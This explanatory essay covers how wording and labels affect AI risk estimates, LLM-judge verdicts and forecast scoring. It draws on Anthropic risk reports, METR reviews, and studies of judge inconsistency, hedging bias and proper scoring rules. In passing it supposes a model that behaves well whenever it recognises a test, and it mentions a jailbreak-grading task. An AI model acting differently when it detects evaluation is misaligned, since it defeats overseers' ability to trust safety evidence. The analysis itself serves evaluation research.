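Labels like these can hide large changes and exaggerate small ones. If "very low" means anything under 1%, the risk could rise ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without a new label, but a further rise to 1.1% would change the label. The April comparison with earlier models was useful because readers could see from it that the risk had risen even though the label had not changed.

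Anthropic (2026) first gave its June rating of alignment risk as "low" in the summary of its documentation for Claude Mythos 5, then corrected this to "very low" to match a later section. Because of the one missing word, someone who read only the original summary would have thought the company had raised its estimate.

When the rating did rise, Anthropic attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Greater uncertainty can be a good reason for a higher estimate, though it may sound milder than the Axios headline about rising risks. Suppose a developer is confident that a risk is 0.1%. After an incident, it thinks 0.1% and 1.9% are equally plausible. Its overall estimate should then be the average, 1%, which is ten times higher, even though the model may be no more dangerous than before.

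The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment rating into narrower claims. One is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive (affecting a model's behaviour in general) is "very unlikely". There are four supporting claims, based on different evidence, and in them this kind of misalignment, or a less specific version of it, is rated "unlikely" twice and "somewhat unlikely" twice.

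Weak pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion than any of them does alone. Suppose a reader starts at 50%, and each of two independent pieces of evidence would alone lower the estimate to 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Together they give odds of 1 to 16, or about 6%. If both pieces could fail for the same reason, such as a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the estimate might stay close to 20%, so a reviewer has to check whether the evidence is independent. Readers who go by the words alone might accept the stronger conclusion too easily, since two negative phrases together tend to lower people's estimates.

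The claims also switch from the chance of a problem to the chance of preventing harm. Misalignment of this kind is "very unlikely", but the catastrophic harm it might cause is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". To find the chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail, a reader has to subtract the second probability from 1 and multiply the result by the first. If the phrases mean 1% and 70%, the answer is 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.3%. If they mean 10% and 55%, it is 0.1 × 0.45 = 4.5%, fifteen times higher. Both readings are reasonable, so a reader needs the company's definitions to choose between them.

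### When reviewers disagree about more than a label

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. The disagreements it describes are mostly about evidence and thresholds, and better wording would not settle them.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its rating of "very low". This is a criticism of Anthropic's argument, and METR could make it even if it thought the risk was very low.

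In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's August edition that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low. But METR considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. These two conclusions are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. Someone who read only the word "low" would miss the disagreement about the threshold.

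Reviewers also had different amounts of information. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, while METR saw extensive private data for the review of automated research. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the misalignment review but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor wording changes and an improvement in method.

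METR also uses verbal estimates. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research. This estimate is about what an existing model can do, so further tests could support or refute it without waiting for a catastrophe. METR made these observations in September and directs readers to a later assessment based on much more internal information.

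None of this shows that wording biased METR or Anthropic. A bias would be hard to detect from the documents alone, because each reviewer saw only one version of the claims, alongside a lot of evidence. An experiment could give reviewers the same evidence and randomly vary whether the developer's conclusion reads "very low risk", "a 0.5% chance of catastrophe" or "a 99.5% chance of no catastrophe". Any difference in average ratings between the last two would be due to either wording or chance.

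### What a reviewer can check

Even without an outcome, a reviewer can check whether an estimate is specific enough to be right or wrong, starting with how it defines the event. Anthropic's February report uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe potential harms from AI, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. For sabotage, the harm is itself a change in probability, and one of the report's examples is an increase of at least 50% in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. A 50% increase adds half a percentage point to a likelihood of 1% and five points to a likelihood of 10%, so the same definition covers very different amounts of added danger.

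A reviewer also needs to know which developers' risk the label covers. Anthropic distinguishes between the risk its own systems add beyond that from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. A company could truthfully call the first very low while the second was high, for instance if competitors already offered equally dangerous models.

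The February summary gives neither a time period nor a probability range for its four ratings. A reader might take "very low" to cover the three to six months until the company's next planned report, the model's whole period of use, or all its later effects. Without a probability range, the reader can't tell whether one developer's "low" is safer than another's "moderate".

Test scores don't help reviewers judge risk unless the developer says what results would cross its threshold. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the biological tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Scores rose, but not enough to cross the company's next threshold, and he asks what kind of higher score would have crossed it. If a developer states this in advance, reviewers have something to check long before any harm occurs.

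The evidence can be the hardest part to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside readers can check whether METR's public reasoning makes sense, but they must rely on its judgment for the rest, so tone and reputation will probably influence them too much.

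Surveys can require experts to give more precise estimates. MIT FutureTech asked experts to assess 24 AI risks from 2025 to 2030, assuming that companies and governments continue their existing practices. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who gives catastrophic harm 2 points must give the other levels 98, so readers see both the estimated chance of catastrophe and the chance of a less harmful outcome. The experts may still be wrong, and they may disagree about what counts as "severe", but readers know the number each expert gave and the period it covers.

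### How the survey question can move the estimate

The way a survey asks for a probability can influence the answer. In *Probability, danger, and coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1995) showed young adults descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone, whether the patient was "dangerous", and whether coercion was justified. The probabilities people gave depended strongly on the response scale, which suggests they had no definite number in mind before they saw the scale.

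Surveys about AI often use one of two forms of question. In a fixed-date question, respondents give the probability that something will happen by a certain year. In a fixed-probability question, they give the year by which it has, say, a 50% chance of happening. Someone with a complete and consistent forecast would give matching answers to both.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, used both forms of the question in a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults, with each respondent answering one. They asked when there would be an AI system that can experience the world from its own point of view, including feelings such as pleasure and pain.

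| Group | Fixed date: median probability by 2100 | Fixed probability: median year for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 70% | 2100 |
| US adults | 60% | 2075 |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, compared the medians, and found no significant difference between the two forms of the question (p = 0.882), even though the fixed-probability answers look much more confident. The survey is therefore not good evidence that the form changed people's central estimates.

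The gap in the table could still be real, because the test compared the middle of people's forecasts and the table shows the later part. Respondents to the fixed-probability form also could not answer "never", which would produce such a gap. Asked separately, the researchers gave an average chance of 29% that AI systems will never have subjective experience, and the public gave 37%. Anyone who gave "never" more than a 10% chance believed the probability would never reach 90%, but still had to name a year when it would. Dreksler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier and less reliable.

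## LLM judges and the wording of the grading question

The wording of either the forecast or the grading question can affect a grade. A forecast may give a bill "a 70% chance of passing" or "a 30% chance of failing", and the grader may have to answer "Was this forecast accurate?" or "Was it inaccurate?" The congruency effect comes from the wording of the forecast. Changing only the question is a separate test, because the grader reads the same forecast each time. A grader who answers yes to both questions has contradicted herself, whatever the forecast was.

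A grading question can also use negative words for both the forecast and the outcome. "Was it inaccurate to give the bill a 30% chance of failing?" uses "inaccurate" and "failing", and a grader may lose track of which answer counts in the forecaster's favour.

### Questions put to human raters

Researchers who ask people to rate AI-generated text often don't publish the questions they asked. Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020), in *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, sampled 81 papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that used human raters, only 8 reported the wording. Readers of the other 43 could not check whether the wording favoured the researchers' own system.

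The paper gives an example in which a researcher compares sentence A, from a new model, with sentence B, from an older one. Asking "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" assumes that A is more fluent, which the researcher can avoid by asking "How do sentence A and sentence B compare in terms of fluency?" Instructions can bias the result in the same way. If they describe sentences ending in a full stop as more formal than those ending in an exclamation mark, and the new model only uses full stops, raters can tell which sentences they should call formal.

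These examples are hypothetical, and Schoch and colleagues did not measure how much any of them changes ratings. The closest evidence they cite is a 2012 study by Dell and colleagues, in which people tended to prefer a technology if they knew the interviewer had developed it, even when it was worse than the alternative. That shows a wish to please the interviewer, which is different from reacting to the word "accurate" or "inaccurate".

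Schoch and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the wording, scale and order of their questions, how many each rater answers, and a definition of the quality they want rated. The definition would matter a great deal for forecasts, because many people take "accurate" to mean that the forecaster picked the winner.

### Asking an LLM judge opposite questions

A researcher can put both versions of a question to the same LLM judge without the first answer affecting the second. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 judges and four tasks in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*. One task concerns jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model help with something its developer forbids.

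| Task | Items | Question | Opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 1,000 | Is the answer truthful? | Is the answer not truthful? |
| Jailbreaks | 300 | Did the response provide concrete guidance towards the forbidden goal? | Did the response avoid such guidance? |
| Toxicity | 1,000 | Is the text toxic? | Is the text non-toxic? |
| Grammar | 1,000 | Is the text grammatically correct? | Is the text grammatically incorrect? |

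The judges had to think step by step, then give a one-sentence reason and a yes or no. Only the yes or no counted towards the results.

Suppose a judge answers both toxicity questions about 100 texts:

| | "Non-toxic?" Yes | "Non-toxic?" No |
|---|---|---|
| **"Toxic?" Yes** | 3 | 50 |
| **"Toxic?" No** | 40 | 7 |

The inconsistency rate is the share of items that get the same answer to both questions. Here it is 3 + 7 = 10 out of 100, or 10%.

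Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes whatever the question. A consistent judge says yes exactly once per pair, so half of its answers are yes. This judge said yes 53 times to one question and 43 times to the other, which is 96 out of 200, or 48%. Its acquiescence is therefore −2 percentage points, meaning that it leans slightly towards no. The same figure comes from

acquiescence = (yes to both − no to both) / 2 = (3% − 7%) / 2 = −2 points

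A bias like this changes the results a researcher would report. In this case, 53 of the texts are toxic according to the judge's answers to "Is it toxic?", and 57 are toxic according to its answers to "Is it non-toxic?" The gap between the two totals is twice the acquiescence. A judge with zero acquiescence gives the same total either way, but it may still contradict itself about many individual texts.

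### How often the judges contradicted themselves

All 14 judges gave some contradictory answers. These seven cover the range, with inconsistency in percent and acquiescence in percentage points:

| Judge | Truthfulness | Jailbreaks | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.10 | 6.67 | 3.20 | 6.80 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.60 | 10.67 | 2.10 | 4.70 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
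| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.30 | 11.00 | 4.80 | 2.90 | 7.00 | +2.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.50 | 5.46 | 3.20 | 7.40 | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.80 | 12.67 | 70.90 | 4.30 | 26.42 | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.70 | 63.00 | 44.94 | 45.40 | 59.51 | −18.22 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.36 | 80.08 | 34.18 | 91.55 | 66.29 | +0.19 |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training. Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B gave contradictory answers on 70.9% of the toxicity items, compared with only 5.7% for the 7B version.

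A judge that answered at random would have an inconsistency rate of about 50%, so the two smallest judges in the table did worse than guessing. A rate above 50% means a judge tends to repeat its answer when the question is reversed. Hwang and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 3B often answered no to both questions.

All four Llama models leaned towards yes and all four OpenAI models towards no, while some Qwen models leaned towards yes and others towards no. Apart from Qwen 2.5 3B's, these leans look small in percentage points, but they account for much of the inconsistency in the better judges. The published figures imply that GPT-5 answered no to both questions for about 3.7% of items and yes to both for about 1.0%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the implied shares are about 1.8% and 6.6%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the pattern, but they did not test this.

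Chance explains little of the inconsistency in GPT-5-mini, the best judge. When it answered identical questions three times, its answers disagreed 0.8% of the time, compared with 5.69% when the question was reversed.

If the two questions are exact opposites, one of the answers in every contradictory pair must be wrong. GPT-5-mini's inconsistency rate of 5.69% therefore implies that at least 2.8% of its answers were wrong, averaged across the tasks. The true error rate could be much higher, because a judge can also be consistently wrong. A judge that called every text toxic, for example, would have an inconsistency rate of zero.

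### A contradiction by GPT-5

In one jailbreak item, the forbidden goal was a plan to steal from a charity. Asked whether the response provided concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered no, because the response gave only vague descriptions, such as setting up a fake charity. GPT-5 contradicted this when asked whether the same response avoided concrete guidance. It again answered no, this time because creating a fake charity and soliciting donations on social media was a specific tactic.

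GPT-5 also made the opposite mistake. It generated one explanation that a response about a violent video game provided concrete guidance, and another that the response avoided it. Anyone who read only one of these explanations could easily have found it convincing.

However, "provide" and "avoid" may not be exact opposites. A reader might think that a response with one half-useful hint does neither, and GPT-5 contradicted itself more often on this task than on the others. This can't explain all of the contradictions, because GPT-5 also contradicted itself on 5.6% of the items that used "truthful" and "not truthful", which are exact opposites.

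Forecasts are more often neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. When an event given a 60% chance doesn't happen, someone could reasonably refuse to call the forecast either "right" or "wrong". This may be why the separate groups that Yeung asked about "right" and "wrong" leaned towards answering no by 12 to 14 points on the same measure, far more than GPT-5 did.

None of the four tasks involved comparing a probability with an outcome. The judges were all models from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released stronger ones. The results show that reversing a question can change an LLM judge's verdict, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen when today's models grade forecasts.

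### Noise in close comparisons

The 0.8% baseline is also specific to its judge and tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two older OpenAI models which of two good answers was better, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same task. Yagubyan varied which answer came first, so the order may explain some of these differences. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, favoured the first answer on 72% of the tasks.

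Replacing the instructions with an equivalent version changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. That figure comes from only ten questions, and a judge's majority can change by chance when its verdicts are nearly evenly split. Verdicts may be just as split between two forecasts with similar probabilities, so a test of wording also needs to measure how often the same judge's majority changes on the same forecasts when the wording stays fixed.

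### How LLM judges treat hedged answers

Reversing the question doesn't change the answer being graded. Other experiments, such as those on annotators' bias against uncertainty, change how confident the answer sounds while keeping the question fixed.

Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, had seven LLMs grade answers to job interview questions. Each of the 100 questions had a confident answer and a hedged answer with the same content. The hedges were phrases such as "I think" and "it seems", placed to sound like a manner of speaking rather than a lack of knowledge. In each simulated interview, the LLM scored answers to ten questions on a five-point scale, then decided whether the candidate should advance.

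Confident answers scored 3.276 on average and hedged answers 2.610, about 20% lower. The abstract gives 25.6%, which seems to be the same gap as a share of the lower score. Every judge scored the confident version higher, and candidates who hedged were less likely to advance without reservations.

The penalty is hard to defend if the hedges are only a habit of speech. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research in which women used slightly more hedges in interviews than men (22.1 per thousand words against 20.3), so the penalty could also put women at a disadvantage. But an interviewer may reasonably take "I think" as a sign that a candidate is unsure, and a judge has no information showing that the researchers meant it only as style.

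Probability forecasts would allow a cleaner test. "I think there's a 70% chance of rain" and "There's a 70% chance of rain" have the same Brier score, and the 70% already includes the forecaster's doubt. A judge asked only about accuracy would have no good reason to prefer either.

More recent work suggests that hedging in itself has little influence on which answer a judge prefers. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, asked 21 LLM judges, including several from 2026, to choose the better of two answers in 50,013 pairs. Separately, each judge said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, hedging or correctness. Cao and colleagues then fitted a model to each judge's choices:

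P(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

d is +1 if the judge rates A higher on an attribute, −1 if it rates B higher, and 0 if it gives no stable answer. The weight w is how strongly the attribute predicts the judge's choice, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The table gives the average size of the weight, scaled so that the average attribute has a weight of 1. It also shows how often two judges agreed about an attribute when they preferred different answers.

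| Attribute | Size of weight | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of final answer | 3.94 | 66.0% |
| Calibration | 1.94 | 62.4% |
| Confidence | 0.83 | 84.4% |
| Hedging | 0.57 | 89.4% |
| Expression of uncertainty | 0.56 | 88.9% |

"Calibration" here means how well calibrated an answer seemed to the judge, since nobody compared stated probabilities with outcomes. Judges tended to prefer the answer they considered better calibrated. But when they disagreed about which answer was better, they often also disagreed about which was better calibrated. They agreed much more readily on which answer hedged more.

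The small weight for hedging is compatible with the hiring study because it measures only what hedging adds after the model accounts for the other 86 attributes. If "I think" makes an answer seem less clear or less likely to be correct, the model counts that penalty under clarity or correctness. The model also splits the influence of doubt among several overlapping attributes, including hedging, expression of uncertainty and confidence. The hiring study measured the total effect of adding hedges, which is closer to what a forecaster would want to know when choosing her words.

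### Comparing LLM judges with people

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how people and LLM judges respond to irrelevant changes. They altered answers to 4,500 questions by changing features such as tone or length, or by adding a note about the author or earlier reviews. Seven LLM judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Unfavourable changes lowered every judge's average score, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

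For four kinds of note or marker, three graduate students in computer science also compared 250 pairs of original and altered answers. They used a five-point scale on which 3 meant the two were equally good.

| Unfavourable addition | Change in score from Llama-3.1-8B (1–10 scale) | Students' rating of overall quality (3 = equal) |
|---|---|---|
| Most earlier reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 | 2.97 |
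| The author is an extremist | −0.94 | 2.98 |
| The claims need citations | −0.79 | 2.96 |
| No human has reviewed the answer | −0.57 | 2.99 |

The students' ratings barely changed, while the LLM judge lowered its scores by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge was overreacting to the notes rather than responding to a difference in quality that people would also notice.

The comparison was not quite fair to the LLM, though, because the students saw both versions side by side and could tell that only the note had changed. The LLM scored each answer alone and may have treated bad reviews as evidence, especially for a question it couldn't answer itself. People who saw a single answer with the note might also have marked it down. The published ratings don't separate favourable notes from unfavourable ones, so if the students saw both kinds, opposite shifts in their ratings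 could have partly cancelled out.

Treating reviews as evidence would not explain all of the judge's scoring. A note that most earlier reviewers had *liked* the answer also lowered its score, by 0.46 points. A claim that the answer had been carefully revised raised it by 0.77 points.

None of these notes is a hedge or reverses the polarity of a statement, so the study doesn't show whether people or LLMs are more sensitive to the wording of a forecast.

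LLM results are generally weak evidence about human graders. Llama models tend to answer yes and OpenAI models tend to answer no, so a researcher using a model as a stand-in for people could conclude that people lean either way, depending on the model chosen. It is better to use LLM judges to try out many wordings cheaply, then test the most promising ones on people.

People and LLM judges both seem to agree more about specific qualities than about which answer is better. In 21 cases that Cao and colleagues picked because models disagreed about them, seven human raters agreed on the better answer 57.6% of the time and on specific attributes 92.8% of the time. On a larger set of disputed pairs, LLM judges agreed 49.8% and 84.3% of the time, respectively. The 84.3% figure counts only judgments that stayed the same when the two answers swapped places. Without that filter, LLM judges no longer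 agreed more about attributes than about the better answer in a wider set of pairs, so some of the agreement comes from leaving out the doubtful cases.

### Remedies for LLM judges

Telling a judge to reason before it answers is not enough to prevent framing bias. Every judge in the paired-question study was told to think step by step, yet GPT-5 gave contradictory answers and produced reasoning to support each one. Xu and colleagues also found that judges still penalised unfavourable changes when they had to explain their scores before giving them.

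Repeating the question reduces random noise. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote took 11 trials on average to match the verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability, and 15 for the least stable questions.

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer can make a wording bias worse. Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of saying no, both to "Is this forecast accurate?" and to "Is it inaccurate?" If it answers each question once, it contradicts itself by giving the same answer to both 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). With a majority vote over 11 trials, the chance of a no rises to about 92% for each question, and the judge contradicts itself about 86% of the time. Voting makes each answer more repeatable but not more accurate. Asking both questions exposes the contradiction, though it doesn't show which answer is right.

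Kharchenko and colleagues tried three methods for reducing the penalty on hedged interview answers. The penalty shrank considerably for some models, but others stayed as biased as before or became more biased.

Developers with access to a model's internal activations can also reduce bias by editing them. Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedges by removing a direction from the activations. Xu and colleagues used a similar method with LLM judges. They found a direction that corresponded to an unfavourable note and subtracted it while the judge read an answer with such a note. This brought the scores close to those for the original answers. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had far less effect, so the improvement did not come from simply disturbing the model. Xu and colleagues present this as a test of what causes the bias, not as a finished remedy.

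They also used the activations to predict when a note would lower a judge's score. On three sets of questions held out of its training, the predictor had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it ranked a randomly chosen affected case above a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time. An LLM given only the text had an AUC of 0.63. A developer could use such a predictor to decide which grades a person should check.

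Cao and colleagues changed how much each attribute counted towards the verdict, without changing the judges themselves. For each source of data, they learned new weights from reference labels, which recorded the better answer according to people, another AI or a benchmark. Average agreement with the labels on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. On the four judges used to compare methods, new weights learned from 256 labels per source raised agreement by 1.7 to 4.1 points. Fine-tuning the judges on the same number of labels changed agreement by −2.1 to +1.9 points, though with all the labels fine-tuning did better on three of the four. Listing the six most important attributes in the judge's instructions raised agreement by 1.2 to 3.0 points.

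If the labels are biased against hedging, the new weights would be too. For forecasts with known outcomes, a developer could instead label the forecast with the lower Brier score as better. The weights would then show which features of a forecast's prose go with accuracy, and hedging would count against a forecaster only to the extent that hedged forecasts had been less accurate.

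## Which scores stay the same when a forecast is reworded

A forecaster's Brier score doesn't depend on whether she names an event or its complement, but her calibration table can change completely if she restates only some of her forecasts this way.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score survives rewording because replacing p with 1 − p and o with 1 − o only reverses the sign of the difference:

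((1 − p) − (1 − o))² = (p − o)²

The other common choice is the logarithmic score:

o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)

One of the two terms is always zero, so the score is just the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Making the same substitutions gives

(1 − o) ln(1 − p) + o ln p

which has the same two terms in the opposite order. If A wins, "70% A wins" and "30% A loses" both score ln 0.7, or −0.36. The best possible score is 0.

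The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when an event happens that the forecaster had almost ruled out. If she gave it a 1% chance, her Brier score is 0.98 and her logarithmic score is −4.6. If she gave it 0.01%, her Brier score barely changes (0.9998), but her logarithmic score falls to −9.2. After a disaster, two developers who had given it very different tiny probabilities would therefore get very different logarithmic scores but almost the same Brier score. If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the logarithmic score is minus infinity, so one mistake can outweigh any number of good forecasts.

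These proofs assume that the forecaster's probabilities for an event happening and not happening add up to 100%. A model asked two separate questions might give a bill a 70% chance of passing and a 40% chance of failing. If the bill passes, the Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16. They differ because the model has made two different forecasts, since a 40% chance of failing implies a 60% chance of passing. Yang and colleagues found that most of the models they tested already handled mutually exclusive events consistently.

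### Why proper scores reward honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report gets the best expected score. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability b but reports r. Her expected Brier score is

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b(1 − b) + (r − b)²

She can't do anything about b(1 − b), which comes from the uncertainty of the event. The other part is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when r = b. With a belief of 0.7, the expected scores are:

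| Reported probability | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 |

A score can stay the same when a forecast is reworded and still be improper, meaning that it rewards forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is the same for an event and its complement, but a forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance can improve her expected score from 0.42 to 0.30 by exaggerating to 100%.

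A proper score can also depend on a forecast's wording. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that gives a model c points if its answer is right and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong, where c is the stated confidence. A model gets the best expected score by stating its true confidence. But if someone used this rule for forecasts, a 50% forecast would score 0.50 when the event it named happened and −0.19 when it didn't, so the formula itself would produce the congruency effect. Tan and colleagues designed the rule for models answering questions, where a right answer should score higher than a wrong one.

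Yang and colleagues also grade models by the return on imaginary one-dollar bets. Each bet goes on whichever of "yes" or "no" would be the better value at the market price if the model's forecast were correct. Swapping "yes" and "no" doesn't change the bet. But if the market price is 50%, forecasts of 55% and 95% lead to the same bet, so the return can't show which was closer to the truth.

| Score | Same after rewording? | Is honesty the best policy? |
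|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Yes | Yes |
| Logarithmic score | Yes | Yes |
| Distance from the outcome | Yes | No |
| Return on bets | Yes | Yes, but some dishonest forecasts do equally well |
| Tan and colleagues' rule | No | Yes |
| Calibration error | No | Not always |

### How rewording can hide miscalibration

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 events (group A) a 70% chance, and 50 of them happen. She gives each of another 100 events (group B) a 30% chance, and 10 happen. A calibration table shows that she overstates the probability by 20 points in both groups.

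She now restates group B as "a 70% chance that it will not happen". Ninety of these restated forecasts come true. With the 50 from group A, that makes 140 of the 200 forecasts in the 70% row, or exactly 70%, so she looks perfectly calibrated even though her beliefs haven't changed.

Her Brier score stays at 0.21. Before the rewording, group A averages 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.29 and group B averages 0.1 × 0.49 + 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.13, so the overall average is 0.21. After the rewording, the overall average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

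A formula that Yang and colleagues credit to Murphy (1973) shows where the miscalibration went. It splits the average Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability in each row of the table and the share of its events that happened. Despite the name, lower is better.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each row's share and the overall share. It is high when a forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones.
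- Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall share of events that happened. It depends on the questions and not on the forecaster's skill.

| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Group B restated | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In the original wording, both rows are off by 0.2, and 0.2² = 0.04. Overall, 30% of the events happened, and the rows' shares (50% and 10%) each differ from that by 0.2, so resolution is also 0.04. After the rewording there is only one row, so the table no longer shows that she overstated the probabilities or that she could tell group A from group B.

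The problem comes from restating only some of the forecasts. If she had restated all 200, 50% of the forecasts in the 30% row and 90% of those in the 70% row would have come true, so both gaps would still be 20 points. Restating only group B put forecasts that were 20 points too high in the same row as forecasts that were 20 points too low.

Graders should therefore fix the polarity of every question before they see the forecasts. Otherwise a forecaster, or a grader who likes her, can choose wordings whose errors cancel. The choice of wording has even more effect once the results are known. For example, rewording can turn three 50% forecasts that all failed into three that all came true, although each has a Brier score of 0.25 either way.

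Errors can cancel by accident even when the polarity is fixed early. The organisers would have produced the same flattering table if they had happened to ask whether each group A event would happen and whether each group B event would *not* happen. For risk estimates, it makes sense to ask in every question whether the harm will happen, so that a habit of understating risk always produces errors in the same direction.

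Some people avoid the choice by always recording the side above 50%, which is the change that hid the error here. Another method is to enter every forecast twice, once for the event and once for its complement, which makes the table independent of wording. But in this example the 70% row would still contain 140 successes out of 200, and the 30% row would contain 60. Both methods can show that a forecaster is too sure of herself in general, but not that she overestimates how likely events are to happen.

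### What calibration leaves out

Somebody who always forecast the base rate of 30% would be perfectly calibrated and would have the same Brier score as the original forecaster, 0.21. Her ability to separate the groups improved her score by 0.04, but her overstatement worsened it by the same amount. If she had subtracted 20 percentage points from every forecast, she would have scored 0.17.

To allow for how easy the questions were, graders can report the improvement over a baseline:

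skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score)

With the base rate as the baseline, the original forecaster has a skill of 0, and her corrected forecasts would have a skill of about 0.19. Rewording the forecasts doesn't change their skill as long as the baseline forecasts are reworded too.

Yang and colleagues use market prices as their baseline because the same event can be hard to predict a week ahead and nearly certain a few hours before it ends. They also exclude forecasts made in the last three hours, when success depends mostly on having the latest news.

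### How many forecasts a comparison needs

Even a proper score is noisy, because it rewards honesty only on average. Suppose events have a true probability of 70%, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 80%. The honest forecaster scores worse by 0.05 when an event happens and better by 0.15 when it doesn't, so her expected advantage is only 0.01 per event. It takes about 340 independent events before that advantage is twice its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the average. Against someone who says 100%, it takes about 38.

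Real comparisons can be close even with many more events. On the 1,367 events in Yang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of 0.006. The difference is too small, given these margins, to show which was better. Comparing the scores event by event would be more precise, because an upset that worsens the model's score usually worsens the market's too. Entering each forecast a second time as its complement would not help, since it doubles the rows without adding information.

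### Proper scores as training rewards

Developers often train models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model has no reason to admit doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence q after each answer and used a different reward:

reward = k − (q − k)²

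where k is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They call the method RLCR, for "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards". They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that came with paragraphs to read, and removed some of the useful paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. They also trained it separately on mathematics.

| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error |
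|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, same kind of test | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Reading, six other tests | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, similar tests | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other tests | Correctness only | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
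| | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.28 | 0.25 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy, though the errors on unfamiliar tests were still large. Much of the gain came from no longer assigning full confidence to every answer. In the top row, the Brier score and the calibration error both equal the share of wrong answers (37%), as they would for a model that always assigned 100% confidence. A model that was right 62.1% of the time and always assigned 62.1% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.235. Only the remaining improvement, to 0.21, required the model to distinguish its better answers from its worse ones.

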